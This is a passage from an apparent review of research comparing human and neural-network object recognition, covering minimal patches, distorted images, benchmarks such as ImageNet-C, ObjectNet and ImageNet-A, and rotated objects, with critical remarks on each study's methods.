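The human gap is a difference between shares of people, while the network's gap is a difference between two probabilities from a single network, so comparing them does not show that the network's limit is sharper. A single network's probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, but the share of people who recognise a patch can fall by 99 points only if nearly everyone fails at the same step. A fairer comparison would use the share of many separately trained networks that recognise each patch.

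Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found sharp drops with a different method. They used photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories and trained 16 networks, one for each patch size from 2 by 2 to 32 by 32. Each network scored every patch of its size in a photograph and chose the label that scored highest on any patch.

For 3,492 of 5,000 test photographs, reducing the patch size by a single step of two pixels lowered the probability of the correct label by more than 0.5. This drop came at different patch sizes for different photographs, so average accuracy fell smoothly even though most photographs had a sharp limit.

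Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then searched for patches closer to the 2016 definition. A network had to give the correct label a probability above 0.5 for the patch, but not for any of nine slightly smaller patches inside it. On average, the probability was 0.64 lower for the highest-scoring of the nine than for the original patch. Some of this drop may have occurred because a different network judged each patch size.

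They also tested human-selected patches from two of the original photographs, an airplane and a bird. The average drop for these patches was only 0.11, close to the 0.14 that Ullman and colleagues found. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that the number of possible answers explains the difference. Their networks chose among ten categories, while people could name any object. A piece of a wing may be too small for a person to name the bird but large enough for a network to rule out a car, a frog or a tree. This would also explain why most of the patches that the networks could just recognise were too small for people.

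### One row or column of pixels

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) showed that a much smaller change can make a network fail. They tested three convolutional networks, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, on 500 photographs from ImageNet. They cut every possible square of several sizes out of each photograph and checked whether the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Then they compared each square with its neighbours one pixel away, and with squares two pixels smaller inside it.

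Two such squares look almost identical to a person, yet a network could be right about one and wrong about the other. When a square's sides were 20% as long as the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of trimming two pixels changed whether ResNet was right in almost 8% of cases. When the sides were 80% as long, so that the square contained most of the photograph, the figure was almost 2%. Shifting a square by one row or column had similar effects. These changes corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones.

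Networks' known sensitivity to an object's position doesn't explain the result. Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of position separately, using a small network with pooling, which keeps only the strongest response within an area and discards its exact location. They placed 12-pixel images on a black background and moved them by one pixel. The answer changed for 75% of the positions with little pooling and for 10% with pooling over the whole image. But when they instead moved the visible window across a photograph by one pixel, the answer still changed for about 65% of 12-pixel windows.

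The difference is that moving the window also changes the content, because one strip of pixels enters and another leaves on the opposite side. Standard techniques such as training on cropped photographs reduced these failures, but many remained. Srivastava and colleagues also give examples from YOLO, a program that finds and labels the objects in a photograph. A one-pixel shift could change both the location and the label it gave an object, even though nobody had altered the photographs to mislead it. The networks in this experiment are more than ten years old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

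To test whether people had the same difficulty, the team took 40 pairs of squares in which trimming changed a network's answer. One group of 20 people labelled the squares the network had got right, and another group of 20 labelled the slightly smaller squares it had got wrong. People's success rates differed by 14.5 points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56 points. With groups this small, some of the human difference could be due to chance.

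The table collects these results. Some of the numbers are shares of people and others are probabilities, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact values.

| Patches selected by | Study | Drop for people | Drop for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ullman and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| People (two photographs) | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | not tested | 0.11 |
| Networks | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.56 |
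| Networks | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | not tested | 0.64 |
| Networks | Funke and colleagues | not tested | 0.99 |

People and networks each have a large drop in recognition on the patches they selected themselves, and a small drop on the patches the other selected. The large drop is therefore not unique to human vision, and a model's small drop on human-selected patches is not evidence that the model lacks something. Funke and colleagues point out that the same reasoning could be applied to people, who do badly on some patches that networks recognise, yet nobody concludes that people lack features critical for recognition.

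Two of the original findings still hold. The first is that the minimal patches for people and networks are in different places. Srivastava and colleagues compared patches of the same size on six of the original photographs, and the areas for people and networks overlapped by less than 6% in every photograph. People's patches were centred on meaningful parts such as the eagle's head, while the networks' patches often contained mostly background. The networks also had more minimal patches, 13.4 per photograph against 5.3 for people, partly because the search covered every position for networks but not for people.

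Models in 2016 also did poorly at recognising the smallest patches that people can recognise, even after training on patches. This is better evidence for missing features than the recognition gap is, because it doesn't depend on where a model's own limit lies. But only one of the five models was a deep network, so the result mostly concerns older methods.

### Minimal video clips

*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to first-person videos of people working in kitchens. The researchers cropped 36 short clips towards the corners, up to seven times, until fewer than half of the viewers could say what the person was doing. The 4,360 participants typed their answers in up to three words. The researchers compared their answers with those of Side4Video, a model trained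 on 67,179 other clips, which answered with a verb such as "pour" or "wash".

Just below the human limit, people's recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The model's confidence changed much less, ranging from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues take this to mean that people rely on a few essential cues, especially the hand and the object it is using, while the model relies more on the surroundings.

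The recognition gap is again weak evidence for this, because people's failures, not the model's, determined which clips counted as minimal. Another model had failed on half of the original clips, which probably made the test harder for Side4Video. For "serve" and "peel", the model's average drop was 0.04 points or less, with almost no variation between clips. Its confidence in the correct verb was probably close to zero from the start, so it could hardly fall further.

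An analysis of what each crop removed is more convincing. The crops at which people stopped recognising an action removed, on average, 24 percentage points of the visible area of the object in use. For the model, crops removed about 14 points whether its next answer was right or wrong, so the object's disappearance doesn't explain its failures. Those failures were associated with losing surrounding objects, colour and motion at the same time.

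In one clip of someone putting something down, a crop kept most of the hand and the object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects, and the model changed its answer from "put" to "close". Another crop of the same clip kept 79% of the surroundings but only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand, and the model still answered "put". A test of accuracy alone would count this as a success, even though the action was barely visible. These are selected examples from one model, but they show how a model can be right about a scene without using the part that matters most to people.

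The researchers also divided each minimal clip into five parts and rearranged the parts. People still recognised 129 of the 474 clips, while the model got 48 right. This comparison also favours people, who by definition had recognised all 474 clips in their original order.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published test of current models on the 2016 patches. The best evidence comes from other incomplete or rearranged images, and it is mixed.

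*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) is relevant to the claim that models are insensitive to the exact arrangement of features. It tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same small pieces, arranged differently to show different objects. A model has to use the arrangement to recognise both objects. Performance varied widely. Vision transformers such as DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP were among the best, and the strongest models failed when the researchers stopped them from combining information from distant parts of the image. Some newer models are therefore sensitive to arrangement, although the test used complete images rather than minimal patches.

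*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 models on images of objects whose outlines were broken into disconnected fragments. People can usually join up these fragments by eye, but most of the models failed badly.

Tousi and colleagues (2025) compared people with several kinds of model on partly covered photographs. Vision-language models were more accurate than people on heavily covered photographs, while most models trained on images alone got much worse. The vision-language models' mistakes also resembled people's, whereas the other models favoured certain categories whatever the image showed. But people had to categorise the photographs quickly, which may have lowered their accuracy considerably, since Benoni and colleagues found that people's recognition of minimal patches can keep improving for seconds.

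## Have networks caught up with people on blurred, noisy and faded images?

Networks have partly caught up. In 2017 people were clearly better at recognising distorted photographs. By 2021 the best networks were more accurate than people on noisy and faded images, at least when people had only a fifth of a second to look. People remained better on blurred images, and networks still tend to fail on different images than people do.

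### The early lead of people

For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people online to tell apart ten breeds of dog, such as the basenji and the dalmatian. Participants first studied 25 clear photographs of each breed, which they could look at again while answering. They correctly identified the breed in about 93% of clear photographs, roughly the same as the networks. The researchers excluded one person who scored 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

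The test photographs had either blur or random noise at one of five strengths. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 200 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, because people in a trial run had still done well at 100. People saw the most distorted version of each photograph first and a clearer one only if they answered wrongly, so they couldn't recognise a distorted photograph from having seen a clearer version. The networks VGG16, Inception and ResNet-50 went through the same procedure.

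People were more accurate than all three networks on both blurred and noisy photographs. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. Under heavy distortion, the networks classified most photographs as one or two breeds, regardless of the actual breed. Extra training on blurred or noisy photographs helped, but the networks were still much less accurate than people.

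The experiment favoured people in two ways. The extra training apparently used only the 250 photographs from which the participants had learned the breeds, which is very few for a network. People also had no time limit, and typically spent about six seconds on each photograph in the practice round.

The forced-choice experiments that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018 differed in both respects. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and the networks trained on distorted images had roughly a thousand times as many photographs to learn from. The team first tested three networks on twelve distortions, which none of them had seen in training because they had learned only from ordinary photographs.

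| Human lead over the networks | Distortions |
|---|---|
| None or almost none | Removing colour, swapping colours |
| Small | Low contrast, two changes to the image's frequency content |
| Large | Noise, blur, removing everything except fine detail, rotation, three kinds of local scrambling |

As the images got worse, the networks also became biased towards certain answers. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong noise as a bottle, and many images with another distortion as dogs or birds. The scoring may partly explain the dog and bird labels, because it favoured categories with many ImageNet labels. But it can't explain the bottle labels, because the bottle category has only a few.

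### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos and colleagues then trained several copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a different distortion. Every copy outperformed people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore recognize objects despite heavy noise or blur if it is trained on enough examples of them.

However, this ability rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise makes each pixel brighter or darker by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other.

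Adding more distortions to the training didn't solve the problem. The team trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on all eight kinds of image it had learned from, but was right on only 11% to 14% of images with the noise left out of its training. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, while a network trained on that noise is right more than 70% of the time.

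Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions is not enough, since nobody can include every distortion that might appear in a camera's images. They contrast this with a person at a carnival parade, who can recognise objects through a shower of confetti without having seen one before. Their comparison with people is incomplete, because they measured people's performance on uniform noise but tested people only informally on salt-and-pepper noise. Still, people had never practised most of the twelve distortions in the laboratory and coped with them much better than the networks did.

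### ImageNet-C

A network's score on a distortion therefore means little if the network was trained on that distortion. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) ask researchers not to train networks on the distortions in ImageNet-C, a widely used test introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Almost any other training is allowed.

There are 15 kinds of distortion: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness, changes in contrast, warping, pixelation and JPEG compression. A program applies each at five strengths to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which makes 3.75 million test images.

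Some distortions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. For a distortion $c$, it adds up the error rates $E$ at the five strengths $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over all 15 distortions is the mean corruption error. It is usually given as a percentage, and lower is better. If AlexNet got 80% of the images wrong at every strength and another network got 60% wrong, the other network would score 75%.

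A second measure, the relative score, first subtracts each network's error on clear photographs. It shows how much a network loses because of the distortion, compared with how much AlexNet loses. These were some of the results in 2019:

| Network | Error on clear photographs | Mean corruption error | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
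| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on distorted photographs, but distortion raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had barely become more robust between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement came from recognizing photographs better in general.

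The relative score slightly penalises accurate networks, though. If a distortion made every photograph unrecognisable, AlexNet would lose about 56 percentage points and ResNet-50 about 76, because ResNet-50 started with higher accuracy. A relative score of 105% is therefore weak evidence that robustness had not improved. The ResNeXt networks clearly improved on both measures, and the larger one did better than the smaller.

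Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how stable a network's answers are when an image changes gradually. They made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph shifted, tilted or changed size a little at a time. When the size changed, much as an object ahead of a moving car appears to change size, ResNet-18 gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which introduced ImageNet-C, described the networks of the time as "decidedly subhuman" but tested no people on its images. Researchers can use ImageNet-C to compare networks with each other, but to compare a network with a person they have to show both of them the same images.

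### Larger training sets

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) did this on a much larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 human answers to 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 networks on the same images. Twelve of the sets used the distortions from 2018. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and images combining one object's shape with another's texture.

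The team kept the forced-choice procedure from 2018. Between four and ten people saw each set of images, in a dark room with a calibrated screen, which matters for faint images. Several people now saw the same images, unlike in 2018, so the team could also compare errors image by image. They also changed the scoring so that it no longer favoured dogs and birds.

The numbers below show, for some of the networks, average accuracy over all 17 sets and error consistency with people (kappa).

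| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M version) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

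CLIP was about as accurate as people, ViT-L was slightly more accurate, and Noisy Student was much more accurate. Noisy Student is a convolutional network that learned mostly from photographs labelled by another network. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 image sets, including those with noise and low contrast. People were still more accurate on blurred images, sketches, outlines, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture.

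Blur removes fine detail, much as shrinking a photograph does. People were better than these networks at recognizing blurred images, which suggests they may also have been better at recognizing very small ones.

The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Among three versions of ResNet-50 with nearly the same design, the one trained on 940 million images was almost 12 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on about a million. The version trained on 14 million images already showed most of that gain. In a statistical analysis of all 52 networks, a larger training set was clearly associated with higher accuracy, while being a vision transformer had no clear effect of its own.

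The number of training images can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student learned from a third as many images as the ResNet-50 with the largest training set and was far more accurate. How researchers altered the training images also mattered. SimCLR networks did unusually well on noise and low contrast, and the team traced this to the random changes in colour and blur used in SimCLR's training. Ordinary networks trained with the same changes did just as well. But training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples lowered its average accuracy on these distortions, from 54.5% without such training to 50.1% with the strongest version.

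Larger training sets also make it harder to know whether a distortion is new to a network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that CLIP's 400 million training images probably included many grey or faint photographs, but few with the stranger distortions. Some of the progress since 2018 may therefore come from training on a wider range of images. Such training would still be useful for cameras in ordinary weather, but less so in conditions that hardly anyone has photographed.

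People might do better with more than one short glance, as they do with minimal patches. On the other hand, the team left out the conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time. If some networks could still recognise those images, the averages understate those networks' lead over people.

### Errors on different images

Higher accuracy did not reliably make a network's errors more human-like. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate of the 52 networks, yet its kappa with people was barely higher than AlexNet's. The largest training set raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points but hardly changed its kappa.

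On the five sets of images where people were still ahead, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, and the relationship was nearly perfect. On sketches, a few networks such as CLIP agreed more with people than with other networks. On the 12 sets where the best networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors.

The measure itself may produce some of this difference. Klein and colleagues showed that kappa cannot be high when two observers differ a lot in accuracy. Becoming more accurate therefore raises the highest possible kappa for a network that is worse than people, because the gap narrows, and lowers it for one that is already better, because the gap widens. Both patterns could appear to some extent even if the way the networks recognise objects had not changed.

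CLIP had the highest kappa. The researchers tested whether better labels were the reason, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs relabelled by CLIP, but it did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most distortions, even though it had also learned from images and text. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to come from combining that kind of training with a vision transformer.

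Networks were much more alike in their errors. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs, but both learned from ImageNet, and their kappa on outlines was 0.68. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on repainted versions of the same photographs had a kappa of only 0.10. The training images therefore seem to strongly influence which images a network gets wrong, sometimes more than its design does. The difference was smaller on silhouettes, where the two figures were 0.71 and 0.67.

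### Distortions graded by human difficulty

Program settings alone don't show whether people find a blur with a standard deviation of five pixels harder than a contrast of 10%. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues put 14 of the 17 sets on a common scale based on the human answers from 2021.

They converted each person's accuracy $a$ into its log-odds, $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out differences close to 100%. Then they compared the average for each distorted condition with the average for clear images:

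$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

For clear images, the average log-odds was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation $s_{\text{clear}}$ of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 80% therefore scores about −2.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about −7.6.

The scores fell into four groups, which can be called almost clear, mild, strong and extreme. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with networks. Grouping the conditions by difficulty also helped explain people's mistakes, which were often similar for different distortions of similar difficulty but could be quite different for weak and strong versions of the same distortion.

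Xu and colleagues tested 31 networks. Most were more accurate than people on almost clear images, but people were often more accurate under strong blur. Strong contrast loss mostly left the ranking of people and networks as it was under mild distortion. The 2021 result therefore still holds under the new grading, though the human advantage on blurred images appears mainly when the blur is strong.

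The team also ranked the networks by how human-like their errors were. They averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement (how often two observers choose the same wrong label), then divided the result by the agreement between people in the same condition. A network that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other would score 1, but none came close.

Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers. Under strong distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally human-like, and both were more human-like than convolutional networks. The paper's introduction swaps the two image-only families, convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its results and abstract both give the order stated here.

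One possible reason is that strong distortion destroys the fine texture that convolutional networks tend to rely on. Another is that their accuracy collapses, and a network that gets almost everything wrong can hardly share a pattern of right and wrong answers with people. The kappa of convolutional networks was close to zero under strong blur and noise.

The ranking of families is more reliable than any single comparison within it. For a distortion with eight strengths, such as blur, each of the four participants saw only 160 images at each strength, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Averaging over many distortions reduces this problem. Xu and colleagues also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a vision transformer. Most of the networks, such as ResNet, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, so the ranking may not hold for the vision-language models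 that people use now.

### Newer vision-language models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 newer vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The models have 4 to 30 billion weights, which anyone can download, and are much smaller than the leading commercial models. The main test had 869 multiple-choice questions about images. The nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% of the questions right with clear images, and roughly 40% without any image.

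The researchers made 133 versions of each image, using 42 distortions at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down. About 80% of the time, a mild distortion lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Even strong JPEG compression usually lowered it by less than one point, but a few changes lowered it a lot.

| Change to the image | Loss in accuracy |
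|---|---|
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points on average |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 points on average |
| Turning the image upside down | 10.3 points on average |
| Strong warping | 23 to 29 points, depending on the model |
| Enlarging the image six times | 26 to 34 points, depending on the model |

Glass blur imitates the view through frosted glass. It was one of the harder distortions in ImageNet-C, and ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet less on glass blur than on any other distortion. Oddly, mild glass blur harmed the newer models more than strong glass blur did. The InternVL models lost 9.8 points at the mildest setting and 7.1 at the strongest.

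Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. They suggest that these models depend heavily on the exact arrangement of neighbouring pixels, because most of them divide an image into patches. The glass blur result may have a simpler explanation. The only setting they list for glass blur is the amount of smoothing, so the stronger versions may partly hide the disturbance to neighbouring pixels that makes the images hard for models.

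The effect of enlargement is even more puzzling, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. The researchers attribute the loss of about 30 points to artefacts from interpolation, the calculation that fills in the new pixels. But that loss is surprisingly large, given that a smoothly enlarged picture looks much the same to a person. Cropping after the enlargement, or the way each model handles very large images, could also have contributed.

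No people took the test, so the researchers themselves chose which strengths to call mild and strong. Nobody measured whether people find mild glass blur easy, or how many of these questions a person would get wrong with a warped or upside-down image. The results show which changes harm these models most, but not whether the models are better or worse than people. Grading the distortions using people's answers, as Xu and colleagues did, would make that comparison possible.

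Longer reasoning did not make up for a poor image. Saxena and colleagues also tested versions of two Qwen models that reason step by step before answering. Across all 133 changes, the smaller one lost 1.8 points on average and the larger one 3.0, compared with about 1.9 and 2.5 for the versions that answered directly.

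## Do networks recognise objects in unfamiliar photographs and poses?

It depends on how the network was trained. Networks that learned only from ImageNet lose a lot of accuracy on sharp, undistorted photographs that differ from their training images, and they often fail when a familiar object is turned on its side. Models trained on images and text have closed most of the gap on unfamiliar photographs. On objects in unusual poses, most models tested in 2024 were still much less accurate than people, although one nearly matched them.

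### A second test set for ImageNet

The mildest test uses new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Their photographs came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it.

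The grids also contained photographs from the original test set, so the team could choose ten new photographs per label whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. These 10,000 new photographs are called ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. One possible reason was that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to the original test photographs. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. In percentages, the relationship was close to a straight line:

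$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A network that was right on 60% of the original photographs would be right on about 46% of the new ones, a loss of 14 points, while one that was right on 80% of the originals would lose 11 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same collection, and accuracy depended strongly on how readily the workers had selected the photographs.

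| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

Surprisingly, the first set was much harder than the original, which had an average selection frequency of 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the difference. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some unclear photographs got a high selection frequency by luck, and the new set was harder than its selection frequencies suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the unexplained drop at about 3.6 points.

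But the extra difficulty affected only networks. The five trained people that Shankar and colleagues tested were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. On objects, their lead over the best model grew from 4 points on ImageNet to 10 points on ImageNetV2.

### Household objects in unusual positions

People usually share photographs that they think look good, so a chair on Flickr is normally upright and seen from the front. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues instead paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 ways to turn the object. Workers lined the object up with an animated box on the phone's screen. The app showed a box rather than a picture of the object because a picture might have led them to choose a similar-looking one.

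The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. Many of those it rejected showed a picture of the object on a screen. The remaining photographs show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also on ImageNet's list of labels. On those 113, six networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-152 was right only 29% of the time. In a preliminary test, seven people were about 95% accurate at reporting which objects were in a photograph.

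Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the unusual backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. For each kind of object, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all objects. The best and worst rooms differed by 15 points. The same procedure gave 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation.

However, ranking the results like this produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. There were only about 41 photographs of each object in each room, so by a rough calculation, chance alone would put the best and worst rooms about 13 points apart. Experiments that rotate an object and change nothing else are better evidence that pose matters.

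Another part of the drop came from clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the named object in each of 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only the contents of the box. The networks were 20 to 30 points more accurate than on the whole photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Borji measured lower accuracy on whole photographs than was originally published, so the gain over the published figures was 10 to 15 points. Borji estimated that at least 15 points of the gap remained even on generous assumptions.

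Some of the photographs also had wrong labels, and others were very hard for people. The 95% figure for people may be too high for this task, since the seven people could name any objects in the scene instead of identifying a particular one.

A little extra training only partly solved the problem. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs of each object, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%. With 64 photographs of each, it reached 50%. On 11 other collections, training on eight photographs per label had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points.

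### Photographs selected because a network failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for photographs that networks get wrong. They downloaded photographs for 200 of ImageNet's labels from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and a search engine. Then they removed every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks recognised in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the correct label a probability above 15%.

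For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. Limiting how often the same mistake could appear left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 clear ones from these by hand. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

Some of the mistakes are bizarre. Networks labelled photographs of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Other mistakes seem to occur because certain things often appear together in training photographs, such as hummingbirds and feeders.

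A newly trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2.2% of the images in ImageNet-A, although ordinary networks recognise at least 90% of normal photographs with the same labels. The best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, correctly classified 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built the set classified about 90% correctly.

The difference between 90% and 2.2% is a poor measure of how people and networks compare in general, because the researchers chose the photographs in two ways that favoured people. They kept only photographs that looked clear to a person. They also removed those that two networks similar to ResNet-50 could recognise, including almost nine in ten of the dragonflies, which is why ResNet-50 did badly.

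ImageNet-A is better evidence that networks share weaknesses. DeiT-base has a very different design from ResNet-50 and was not used to choose the photographs, yet it got 72% of them wrong.

### Training on images and text

Scores on all three tests rose sharply once researchers trained models on images and text from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, and showed the improvement by comparing it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that was exactly as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet's own test photographs. The last column shows a newer model of the same general kind, from Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

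| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 92.6% |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the improvement because its photographs were selected for the mistakes of networks closely related to ResNet-101. ObjectNet is a fairer test because its photographs weren't selected this way, and CLIP still led by 40 points there. The rows can't be compared because the number of possible labels differs between tests. The photographs have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around each ObjectNet photograph to make copies in training data easier to find.

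CLIP's advantage seems to come mainly from the variety of its training images rather than from the text itself, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. Networks they trained on ImageNet photographs with the original captions in place of labels were no more robust than ordinary ones. Text still matters indirectly, because photographs on the internet often come with captions, which lets researchers use hundreds of millions of images that nobody has labelled by hand.

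When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy on photographs collected in other ways fell slightly. Some of what it learned from this training was apparently useful only on ImageNet.

### Objects at random angles

Photographs taken in people's homes differ from ImageNet in many ways at once. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied pose alone, using computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and other things found on streets. They placed each object on a plain background and first tested the network Inception-v3 on ordinary views, where it recognised the objects 83% of the time.

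They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances. For the typical object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these images. It labelled a fire truck as a school bus in one pose and as a fireboat in another, each with a probability of 0.98. Across the 30 objects, the network used 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

The 3.09% figure reflects distance as well as rotation, because many of the objects were far from the camera and the network did better when they were close. Alcorn and colleagues didn't test people, who would probably have missed some of the most distant objects too.

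A second experiment changed one thing at a time, starting from poses that the network got right. A change of about 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough for at least one of the 100 values tried to cause an error. But the starting poses were random, so some may already have been close to poses that the network gets wrong. The network might tolerate a larger change from an ordinary upright view.

The team also reported that AlexNet failed on 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. But AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses, so this is little evidence that the two networks share weaknesses. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, which is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses because there were 999 possible wrong labels.

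Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. After AlexNet was trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects with the same kinds of label, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those particular objects look like from all sides, but not much about how turning changes the appearance of objects in general.

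Image-text training did not remove the problem at first. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D objects, includes a test of CLIP-style models on 12 random views of each object. The models recognised many more objects in at least one of the 12 views than in a typical view. This comparison may overstate the models' sensitivity to rotation, because a model that made unrelated errors on half of the views would still recognise almost every object at least once.

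### People and networks on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people with networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They took computer models of 51 objects and made 180 randomly rotated images of each. A version of Noisy Student, the most accurate network in the 2021 comparison on distorted images, labelled all of them. For each object, the researchers kept an upright image, a rotated image that this network got right and, where there was one, a rotated image that it got wrong. This gave 147 images, 51 upright and 96 rotated.

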